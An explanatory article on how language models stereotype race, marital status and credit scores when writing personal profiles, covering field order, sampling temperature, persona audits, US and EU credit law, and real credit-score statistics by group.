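# Demographic stereotyping in personal profiles written by language models

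## What a generated personal profile is, and why these three fields matter

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The text a user types in is the prompt. If the prompt asks for a description of a person, the model will write one, even if the person doesn't exist or the prompt contains too few facts to describe anyone. That description is a profile, which can be a list of fields, a paragraph, or both. When people use a profile of an imaginary person for design, marketing, simulation or testing, they call it a persona.

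Demographic stereotyping in a profile means tying a trait to a group more strongly or more uniformly than the facts about the person warrant. It can appear in a number, a job title, or the adjectives of a closing paragraph. Race, marital status and credit score are an awkward combination because American law forbids lenders to hold the first two against an applicant but lets them use the third. No known study has audited profiles that combine exactly these three fields, so the evidence has to come from audits of similar formats (personas, simulated survey answers, stories and loan files).

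### Supplied fields and invented fields

The form below is an illustration, not actual model output. Suppose a user asks for a profile of a divorced Black American aged 41, including a name, job, income, credit score and short description.

| Field | Value | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Renee Walker | Model |
| Age | 41 | User |
| Race | Black | User |
| Marital status | Divorced | User |
| Job | Medical billing clerk | Model |
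| Income | $43,500 a year | Model |
| Credit score | 608 | Model |
| Description | Renee is a resilient mother of two who has been rebuilding her finances since the divorce, one bill at a time. | Model |

Age, race and marital status are supplied fields, meaning that the user gave their values. The other five are invented fields, whose values the model made up. The model also made up details outside the listed fields. It made Renee a woman with two children who at some point had financial trouble connected to her divorce. Readers who check only the listed fields can easily miss such details in prose.

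The same form can also be used in reverse. A user might supply the score of 608 and leave race blank, so that the model has to guess a name and whatever the name hints at. Or the user might supply everything except the description, so that any stereotyping has to appear in the wording. In any of these cases, a single profile can't show whether the model stereotypes, because there are certainly divorced Black women of 41 with a score of 608, but it would be a problem if the model gave most of them that score.

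*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts personas into four tiers by how much of each one a model wrote. The lowest tier contains no model-written text. Its age, sex, race and state come from US Census Bureau data that records how often those traits occur together. Most census tables instead report each trait separately, and a program that draws each trait on its own can produce somebody who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. In the second tier, a model adds fields that are measurable in principle, such as income, education and occupation, and picks from the Census Bureau's own categories. The third tier adds open-ended fields such as political views, leisure habits and personality. In the fourth, the model receives the census facts and writes a free-form description.

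Their diagram of the process starts with a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. The process expands those four facts into a profile of Elena Moreno, who has Mexican ancestry, speaks Spanish at home, has a business degree, works as a financial analyst and had an upbringing "deeply influenced by her ancestry and cultural traditions". These added details are plausible, but none were in the data. A second sample persona comes closer to covering the three fields that matter here. It describes a single 27-year-old Asian man in New York with an income of $185,000, but gives no credit score. His industry and job description each look reasonable alone but do not quite fit together, since the industry is financial technology and the job description puts him at a marketing firm.

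How much of a persona the model writes can affect how useful the persona is. Li and colleagues had personas vote in a simulated 2024 presidential election. In the run where Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real result, while those with free descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. The details the model invented shifted the electorate to the left, though nobody had asked for that.

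### What goes into a credit score

A US credit score is a number, usually from 300 to 850, that ranks people by their estimated risk of not repaying debt. Scoring companies compute it from credit reports, which are records of each person's borrowing that three bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep. FICO, the best-known scoring company, publishes approximate weights: 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for amounts owed (including how much of the available credit limit a person is using), 15 percent for the length of the credit history, and 10 percent each for new credit and the mix of credit types, such as cards, car loans and mortgages.

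Credit scoring does not use race, marital status or, to many people's surprise, income. Spouses keep separate credit files, so a couple has no joint score. None of the other fields on Renee Walker's form would therefore be used to calculate her score of 608. The model had no payment record to calculate a score from, so it produced a number that fits the rest of the description.

The other fields are still relevant to a credit score. A divorce can lead to missed payments on a joint card, a low income makes missed payments more likely, and average scores differ between racial groups in the United States. Although these statistical connections exist, it is hard to say how far they justify guessing one person's score.

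### Who produces such profiles

Marketers and product designers have written personas by hand for decades, usually a handful per project, to keep a team focused on a specific customer. Language models made personas cheap to produce. Li and colleagues mention uses in marketing research, economics, political science, clinical psychology, entertainment, recommendation systems and website testing. In survey research, personas stand in for respondents. A model reads a persona and a question, then picks the answer that such a person would supposedly give. Researchers call the result a "silicon sample". Generated personas appeal to researchers because real surveys are expensive, privacy rules restrict what researchers may collect, and census data contains almost nothing about tastes and beliefs. Li and colleagues publicly released about a million generated personas, so a skew in one set can affect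 the work of people who had no part in making it.

Software teams need customer records to fill a banking or insurance system before it goes live, and they would rather not use real customers' data. A model can write thousands of complete records in an afternoon, each with a marital status and a credit score.

Models also write profiles of real people. A loan officer or a landlord can give a model an applicant's documents and ask for a one-paragraph summary. Nearly every field in that summary should be supplied by the documents, and anything the model adds is a claim about someone who may be refused a loan or a flat because of it.

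Real credit scores now appear in chat sessions too. On 20 August 2026 the credit bureau Experian announced that its UK customers could see their scores and score history inside ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026). Experian presented this as a remedy for the generic and sometimes inaccurate money advice that chatbots give from public information. The British score uses its own scale, up to 1,250, so it isn't directly comparable with American scores. The app shows the score to the customer, not to a lender, but the model can draw on it in its next answer, along with anything else the user has mentioned in the conversation, such as a divorce.

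### The three fields in American credit law

The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. According to the legal blog network LexBlog, the Act bars lenders from discriminating against people at any point in a credit transaction because of their marital status, race, color, national origin, religion, age or sex, because they receive public assistance, or because they have used their consumer credit rights in good faith. The list does not include credit scores. Under Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act, a lender that may ask about marriage can offer only "married", "unmarried" and "separated" as answers. An American loan application therefore could not list "divorced", the word on Renee Walker's form, as a separate option.

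For decades lenders could break this law in two ways, according to the court doctrine described in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that produces a disparity between groups. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff had to identify a specific practice and show a statistically significant gap. The lender then had to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and courts accepted only judging creditworthiness. A gap that follows from real differences in credit risk therefore has a recognised defence, which is why lenders are comfortable relying on credit scores.

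The second route has closed, at least for now. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a rule that changed the regulation in three ways, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying to statements of intent to discriminate, so it no longer covers statements that merely create a negative impression. It also restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

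On that last point, the rule treats two of the three fields differently. Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a program, but for-profit lenders may still use marital status under new conditions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026).

Two sets of plaintiffs have sued over the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued in Washington with three others on 27 May 2026, arguing that the change will reduce access to credit. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in Boston's federal district on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, whose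 lawyers are working on the case. Both suits depend largely on what the 1974 statute allows. The CFPB reads it as banning only intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs in the first case argue that the statute itself permits disparate-impact claims and that the agency had no power to abolish them. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the question will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the agency may well win because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

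The rule revising Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, and the plaintiffs in the Washington case did not ask the judge to suspend it. Lenders are therefore working under the revised regulation in early December 2026, while the case is still pending. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The difference matters in practice for a lender that uses a language model. Suppose the model summarises loan applications and writes more negative summaries when the applicant has a typically Black name. If somebody at the bank intended that result, it is disparate treatment and remains unlawful. If nobody intended it and the file doesn't mention race, the natural claim used to be disparate impact, but a plaintiff who brings that claim under ECOA now has to overcome the new rule. Coots and colleagues observed in 2025 that courts had not yet applied either doctrine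 to algorithmic pricing, let alone to generated prose, so some of this is guesswork.

Home loans are a partial exception because the Fair Housing Act also covers them and, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out, the Supreme Court has read that Act to allow disparate-impact claims. But the Act protects "familial status", which concerns children in the household, and not marital status. A mortgage applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim about race, but federal law offers no comparable claim to an applicant harmed by a model's assumptions about divorce.

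### Creditworthiness under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. According to the trade association Leaseurope, these include evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

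Several of the uses above are close to the boundary of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system as high-risk if it turns payment behaviour and income into a number for a mortgage decision, or if a credit agency passes its scores to others who decide on housing or telephone contracts. A system that divides customers into segments for personalised marketing falls outside this category, provided the segments are not used to assess anyone's creditworthiness. So does a chatbot that helps an applicant understand a credit form, even if it comments on how an answer might affect the chance of approval.

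Summaries are harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the Commission gives an example from public benefits, a tool that condenses medical reports for a case handler who then reads the relevant material. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempt, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes software for checking job applicants that combines their work history and online activity with credit data, where the law permits that, and returns labels such as "high risk". The Commission treats this as profiling and denies the exemption, although a human formally reviews the files. By the same reasoning, a model that only shortens a loan file might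 be exempt, while one that adds a sentence about the applicant's reliability since her divorce probably would not be.

These high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

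The amendment also addresses an obstacle to auditing these systems. A company needs to know people's race to find out whether a model treats racial groups differently, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary, to companies that deploy such systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. American auditors have faced a similar obstacle. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied could not lawfully ask borrowers for their race, so it estimated race statistically from their surnames and places of residence. Even when the race field is blank, then, an auditor may be able to estimate race with some accuracy from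 the name and address in a file.

### An imaginary person and a real applicant

Renee Walker's form could be a persona or a file on an actual applicant, and a reader could not tell which from the page. If she does not exist, no lender is deciding about her, and neither ECOA nor the EU's category for credit assessment applies to the profile. If she does exist, the invented fields are unsupported statements about her. Her bank can check 608 against the bureau's figure and the story about the divorce against her payment record, and it should remove the story if the record does not bear on it.

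A persona can't be checked this way, because an imaginary woman has no true score. The only check is to generate many personas and compare them with the population they are meant to represent. The harm is also more diffuse. A bank that designs its products around a few hundred personas like Renee may misjudge what divorced Black women want or can afford, and those women may never hear of a card that would have suited them. American law used to come closer to covering this kind of harm than it does today. According to Rouzer, the older rule on discouragement kept lenders from choosing to avoid Black communities in their marketing.

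Generated profiles can affect real decisions. A bank that trains or tests its scoring system on generated customers builds the language model's assumptions about race, marriage and debt into the data behind that system. In the EU, once the postponed duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine such data for bias, even if the customers are fictional.

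## How a model fills in a profile

A language model would write Renee Walker's form from top to bottom, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The procedure has no separate step for deciding who Renee is. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may specify what kind of person she is, but they also generate it one token at a time.

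### One field at a time

Tokens make up fields, so the same account holds for a whole form. Xu, Yousuf and colleagues (2024), in *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, write the probability of a complete record as a product with one factor per field. With the user's prompt added, the formula is:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | prompt, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

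Here x₁ is the value of the first field, x₂ is the value of the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is a probability distribution over the possible values of one field, and it depends on the prompt and the values of all the fields above it.

The name comes first on Renee's form, so the model generates it from the prompt alone, which specifies that the person is Black, divorced and 41. The model copies those three fields, then generates a job that fits the name and the supplied fields, an income that fits the job, and a score that fits all of them. The description then has to fit a divorced billing clerk with a score of 608, and "rebuilding her finances since the divorce" fits very well. If the score had been 790, the model would probably have written a different sentence, and perhaps given Renee a different past.

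When a model writes a profile as free text, it chooses the subjects as well as the details, whereas the user chooses the fields in a form. *DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) represents each step with two factors, the probability of choosing an attribute and the probability of a value for it. The formula describes the paper's own persona software, which picks attributes from a prepared list of about 8,500, but the distinction is useful for ordinary prose too. A model could mention debt in most profiles of divorced Black women and holidays in most profiles of married white women. Each profile might be plausible, but the choice of subjects would be stereotyped.

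If the user gives no details, the model fills in every field itself. Researchers have characterized this default profile by having models fill in surveys.

### Why the order of the fields matters

In probability theory, the order in which a profile's details are filled in makes no difference. The chance of a certain job multiplied by the chance of a certain score given that job equals the chance of the score multiplied by the chance of the job given the score. Real models don't fully satisfy this rule. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025), which concerns models that can generate text in any order, explains that all orders should agree only after ideal training, with unlimited data and capacity.

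In a table of American locations, latitude and longitude together determine the state. Xu and colleagues show that existing generators produced believable values in each column of such a table but failed to reproduce this relationship. They propose working out which columns depend on which, then training the model on the columns in a suitable order. An older method called GReaT shuffles the columns during training so that the model doesn't rely on one sequence, according to the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025).

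The fields in a credit profile have no obviously correct order. Without a payment record for Renee, the model can base her score only on the fields above it. If the score came right after marital status, the model would have only her name, age, race and divorce. If the score comes after job and income, the model can use those too, although it made them up when her race was already in the profile. The templates that Li and colleagues gave their models list race before income and marital status.

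A name at the top of a form can have a similar effect because it may hint at race long before the model reaches the race field. Models also form internal representations of race, so the hint can influence later fields even if the profile never names a race.

Once a model has written a value into a profile, it treats that value much like a fact from the user. To avoid measuring consistency that the model had itself created, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used personas built from real survey respondents, with 31 attributes each and no model-written text. The paper kept the attributes in one fixed order and acknowledges that a different order might have changed the answers.

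Models often go beyond what they have been told about a user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them six writing tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's flat. A separate model then sorted 143,616 claims about the users, counting a claim as over-inference if it replaced evidence with a group stereotype or had no basis. Every model over-inferred in 35 to 49 percent of its claims. The rate was 27 percent for the most concrete task and 59 percent for the most imaginative, so over-inference is more likely in a free description than in a practical recommendation.

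On average, a second model labelled 31.1 percent of the claims as baseless and 10.5 percent as stereotypes, though the line between a stereotype and a reasonable guess is hard to draw. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 90 percent of them.

In a small follow-up, the models kept a running profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 added inferred attributes at a steady rate, and the five fastest removed at most 5 percent of their earlier inferences. This pilot used only two personas, and its prompt told the models to preserve what they had recorded, which explains some of the persistence. The pattern still resembles what happens within a single profile, where a model normally keeps an invented job or divorce story and builds the rest of the text around it.

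### How sampling can widen a gap

The model gives each possible value a probability, and the software then picks one. Most systems have a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the pick favours likely values. In the usual formula, given for example in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the most likely values more strongly, and at zero the software always picks the most likely value.

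Suppose a credit score field has only two possible values, "above 700" and "700 or below". In this invented example, 60 percent of real people in group A and 45 percent in group B score above 700, and the model has learned both figures perfectly. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and divides it by the sum of the squares. For group A, 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16, so 69 percent of the generated scores are above 700. For group B, 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.2025 and 0.3025, so 40 percent are.

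| How the software picks a value | Group A above 700 | Group B above 700 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| Temperature 1 (faithful sampling) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 29 points |
| Always the likeliest value | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

In the last row, every member of group A has good credit and no member of group B does, even though the model's figures were correct.

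Always picking the most likely value can also erase a gap between groups. If the true shares with scores above 700 were 70 and 55 percent, everybody in both groups would get a score above 700, and people with lower scores would be missing from the profiles. A minority that makes up, say, 12 percent of every occupation would be missing too, because it is never the most likely value.

The exact percentages would differ in practice, because a real score field has hundreds of possible values and temperature acts on tokens rather than on bands like "above 700". But the tendency would be much the same.

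Errors of this kind can build up from field to field. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have professional jobs. In both groups, 80 percent of professionals and 40 percent of everyone else score above 700. Race then affects the score only through the job, and faithful sampling puts 64 percent of group A and 56 percent of group B above 700.

At a temperature of 0.5, a form that asks for the job before the score gives 75 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B a score above 700, which widens the gap from 8 points to about 24. If the form asks for the score first, the shares are 76 and 62 percent, a gap of 14 points. The contrast between the two orders is starker when the software always takes the likeliest value. With the job first, everyone in group A is a professional with good credit, and everyone in group B has another job and a lower score. With the score first,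 everyone in both groups scores above 700. The order of the fields can therefore matter considerably even when the model's probabilities are perfectly consistent, as long as the software sharpens them at each step.

### Collapse at ordinary settings

Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces real-world frequencies only if the model's probabilities match them. The probabilities are often far too concentrated on a few answers in the models behind chat products. Developers build these models by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This further training is called post-training.

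In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with a probability of 30 percent. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar behaviour in every model tested. As the requested probability of a "1" rose, the output switched abruptly from one answer to the other.

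Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. In three model families, Jang and colleagues found that the post-trained version matched the requested distributions less well than its base model, which did not match them very well either. In a fourth family, whose developers released every intermediate version, the error grew at each stage of post-training. These comparisons used fairly small models because matching base versions of the largest ones were not available.

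The same collapse appeared in simulated surveys, the closest of the tests to a profile. Each persona had a race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 percent of persona-question pairs, although real people who share those six traits disagree with one another.

Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 split in a single reply, it gave the right percentages. A model might similarly state the correct share of divorced women with good credit but still give nearly every divorced woman it invents the same kind of score, in which case asking it about the statistics would not reveal the problem.

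The evidence that raising the temperature restores variety is mixed. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split on some of their targets would take a temperature near 17, but the service allows at most 2. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes two models that lost much of their variety after training on preferred survey answers and did not regain it at temperatures from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), by contrast, higher temperatures substantially reduced the collapse in simulated survey answers but also produced more invalid ones.

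*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that changing the temperature never changes the ranking of possible outputs from most to least likely. If a model wrongly assigns the highest probability to a poor score for a divorced applicant, a higher temperature will produce more exceptions, but poor scores will remain the most common.

Some models understate the typical case instead of exaggerating it. In the design study *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated users spread their choices too evenly, which made unpopular options look more popular than they were. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 hardly changed this. An auditor has to measure which error a given model makes.

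### Personas for 41 occupations

In *Generating the Modal Worker* ("modal" means most common), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of this kind for personas. They collected more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations from four models. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The prompt named an occupation and the United States but did not mention race or gender, so the models invented both.

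The team requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. Those counts give about 1.27 million profiles, somewhat below the stated total. Every request started a new conversation, so a model could not balance one profile against the last, and used the provider's default temperature. The researchers then compared the results with 2023 workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

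The table gives the share of profiles that had the most common gender and the most common race in each occupation, as a median across occupations.

| Model | Share with the most common gender | Share with the most common race |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

The study also measured racial variety with entropy, which is zero when every profile has the same race and reaches 2 when four racial groups are equally common. The real workforce averaged about 1.3 within an occupation. Gemini came close at 1.26, but the other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. Even Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers and 96 percent of cooks Hispanic.

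Averaged over occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers were 17 and 12 points too high. The shortfall was proportionally larger for Black workers because their actual share is much smaller than that of white workers, and in many occupations they were almost absent. Security guards and bus drivers were exceptions in GPT-4's output.

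Much of the average surplus of Asian workers comes from particular occupations, such as biologist, where Mistral exceeded the real Asian share by 87 percentage points. In the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all produced slightly too few Asian workers.

The kind of sharpening shown in the credit score example could explain much of the shortage of Black workers, who are a minority in most occupations. It can't explain the shortage of white workers, because they are the largest group in most of the real workforce, and a model that exaggerated the true majority would produce too many of them. Either the models' probabilities must have been wrong before any sharpening, or the comparison with the real workforce must be inaccurate.

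Both are probably true. The official figures count a worker who is Hispanic and white in both groups, whereas the models gave fewer than 1 percent of personas more than one label. Even a well-calibrated model would therefore appear to underrepresent white workers if it gave each person a single label. Among cooks, the overlap is roughly 33 percentage points, about as large as the average white shortfall. But the overlap cannot explain why the white share of Mistral's biologists was 84 points too low.

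In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models reversed the existing gender majority rather than exaggerating it, usually in favour of women. About 23 percent of American chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with a real figure of 20 percent. The researchers suspect that the models' developers overcorrected when trying to increase diversity. If so, tuning a model away from one uniform picture of an occupation can produce another.

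Gender, however, had almost no effect on salary, even though it came earlier in the list of fields. Official figures show a median pay gap of $7,592 in favour of men across the occupations that could be compared. Three models gave men and women the same median salary in the typical occupation, and Gemini's gap was $750. An earlier field does not always affect a later one, so a claim that a model lowers the credit score for a particular race would need to be tested.

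The audit has other limits. It used one wording of the prompt, and earlier research has found that small changes in wording can shift results. The four models are no longer current, and their providers have retired some of the versions, so nobody can repeat the test on those. The researchers did not analyse the names, motivations and biographies, which may well contain more stereotypes.

The models inferred race from occupation, and the direction of that inference also matters for profiles like Renee's. Nearly all their housekeepers are Hispanic, but they might not make most Hispanic women housekeepers, because that probability also depends on all the other jobs a Hispanic woman might have. The profiles also didn't include marital status or a credit score.

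### What happens when the model writes more

The occupational audit held the form constant, while Li and colleagues varied how much of each persona the model wrote, from none in the census-only tier to nearly all in the free descriptions. They drew 1,000 sets of census facts for each state, had six open models expand them, and asked the resulting personas survey questions.

The leftward drift in their 2024 election simulation also appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models' training data presumably included the results of those elections. The drift persisted when the researchers had models vote as personas that other models had written, which suggests that much of it came from the text of the personas. Asking for neutrality in the prompt made little difference.

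Opinions on everyday matters also shifted. As the personas contained more model-written detail, they increasingly chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper ordinary one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no survey of real people for these questions, so they could see which way the answers shifted but not how far each tier was from real opinion. The writing also became more positive and subjective as the models added detail.

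The product formula offers a plausible explanation. The model generates each field from the text so far, including the fields it has already invented, so a slight initial lean towards a cheerful, progressive, well-educated person can grow as the description gets longer. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Li and colleagues changed the amount and type of detail together and did not test each field separately.

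Adding detail to a persona does not always make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues produced much longer profiles, with hundreds of attributes, and report that these cut the gap between simulated and real answers to the World Values Survey by 31.7 percent. Their software draws age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables instead of letting the model choose them, because a model tends to default to the majority culture. It also includes some attributes that have little to do with the person's core traits, to avoid predictable characters.

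The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different surveys and different ways of building a persona, but they suggest that the source of the early fields matters more than the length of the profile. Even in Wang and colleagues' system, the model infers a person's values from the basic demographic facts, writes a life story to match, and derives the hobbies from that story. A stereotype about those facts could therefore still affect the rest of the profile.

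## Telling a stereotype from a real difference between groups

Renee Walker's invented credit score of 608 is close to the median for Black Americans, which was 604 in 2020. A model that gave nearly every Black woman that score would roughly match the median but miss the wide variation within the group. To tell a stereotype from a real difference, an auditor has to know the real figures and decide how closely the profiles should follow them.

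### Credit scores by race

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit bureau records to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They took race from census forms, where people report it for themselves or for someone in their household. They used VantageScore 4.0, a credit score that competes with FICO and also runs from 300 to 850. The medians below come from an earlier version of the paper (2025).

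| Group | Mean score, 2020 | Median score, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 779 |
| White | 719 | 743 |
| Hispanic | 670 | 671 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 641 | 625 |
| Black | 621 | 604 |

The credit score gap between Black and white Americans is already 95 points at age 25 and still 92 at age 60. Missed payments in early adulthood are the main reason. By age 30, 73 percent of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 50 percent of Hispanic, 36 percent of white and 20 percent of Asian Americans. The most common cause was an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill that had gone to a debt collector, followed by medical bills. Mortgages and car loans were much less common causes.

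The difference in average income accounts for about 15 percent of the gap in repayment between Black and white Americans, and adding detailed data on wealth raises the explained share to a third at most. Similar gaps remained even among people who earned more than $300,000 every year. Parents' credit scores alone account for roughly a third of the gap. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages and estimate that at least half of the variation in repayment between hometowns comes from growing up there, though their evidence that this carries over to the racial gap is only suggestive. A model that gives a Black woman a modest income and then a low credit score to match is therefore basing the score on a factor that explains only a small part of the real difference.

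### Credit scores by marital status

There is much less data on marital status. Experian's *Married Consumers Have Higher Credit Scores and Debt Than Single Adults* reports that in the second quarter of 2019, the average credit score was 56 points higher for married adults than for adults who had never married.

An older source, the US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), obtained marital status from a demographic data company. Compared with married men, single men scored 12.8 points lower, single women 11.9 points lower, and married women 1.3 points higher. These points are on the report's own scale, not the 300 to 850 range. The gap between Black and white Americans was 28.3 points, more than twice the gap between single and married men.

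Serious payment problems were more common among single people. The Federal Reserve placed 40 percent of single men in the category for files with a major negative entry, compared with 28 percent of married men. Age is probably part of the reason, because single people tend to be younger and people under 30 scored far below those 62 or older. Marriage might also help people pay their bills, or people with steady finances might be more likely to marry, but simple averages can't separate these explanations.

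None of these figures isolates divorced people. A Federal Reserve (2018) note on young single adults used one of the few datasets that combine credit records with marital status, but it grouped people who had never married with those who were separated or divorced. These averages therefore don't show whether the story about Renee's divorce damaging her finances is typical or unusual.

### When race is an estimate

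Many credit datasets contain no race field, so researchers estimate race from where people live. The Federal Reserve found a gap between Black and white Americans of 28.3 points when it took race from Social Security records, but only 15.2 points when it estimated race from location. Estimating race by neighbourhood mixes the groups wherever people of different races live near each other, which would explain much of the difference.

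Location doesn't always distort the figures this much. Bakker and colleagues also calculated medians from ZIP codes where more than 60 percent of residents belonged to one group, and these came within six points of the true medians for Black, Hispanic and white Americans. But such figures describe places, and readers could easily take them for averages of individuals. Bankrate, for example, quotes Urban Institute medians from 2021 of 727 for white communities and 627 for Black communities.

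Whether credit scores appear equally accurate across races can also depend on how a study determines race. VantageScore estimated race from ZIP codes and found no racial bias in its score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, but when they used recorded race, they found that people of different races with the same score fell behind on payments at different rates. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the ZIP code estimates.

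FICO's *Do credit scores have a disparate impact on racial minorities?* argues that they do not, citing the Federal Reserve's comparison of an ordinary national scoring model with models built separately for demographic groups. FICO sells credit scores, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The claim is about the scoring method, and it could be true even if average scores differ widely between groups.

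### How little an average says about one person

Suppose two groups have average scores of 680 and 730. In both, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 90, which means that about two thirds of people are within 90 points of their group's average. These numbers are invented. If an auditor picks one person at random from each group, the chance that the member of the lower-scoring group has the higher score is:

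P = Φ(−(730 − 680) / (90 × √2)) = Φ(−0.39) ≈ 0.35

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The factor √2 appears because both scores vary, so the difference between them varies more than either score alone. A model that always gave the lower score to the member of the lower-scoring group would be wrong about 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

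Knowing somebody's group also only slightly improves a guess at their score. If the two groups are equally large, the standard deviation is about 93 points across everyone and 90 within either group, so knowing the group reduces the typical error by about three points.

The difference looks larger at the extremes. In the same example, about 7 percent of the lower-scoring group and 2 percent of the other group have very bad credit, with scores below 550. That makes very bad credit more than three times as common in the lower-scoring group, but 93 percent of that group doesn't have it. People can turn an accurate comparison like this into a stereotype if they remember the ratio and forget the 93 percent.

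Real scores are somewhat more spread out than those in the example. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, report a standard deviation of 108 across US borrowers in Experian data from 2004 to 2015. If that spread applied within each group, a random Black American would outscore a random white American about 26 percent of the time. With the 56-point gap between married and single adults, a random person from the lower-scoring group would outscore one from the other group about 36 percent of the time. Both estimates are rough because they combine different years and scoring systems and assume bell curves, which real scores don't quite follow.

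Differences within each race are also large. Among white Americans from low-income families, those who grew up in Brooklyn average 719 and those from Indianapolis average 629, according to Bakker and colleagues. That 90-point difference is nearly as large as the overall gap between Black and white Americans.

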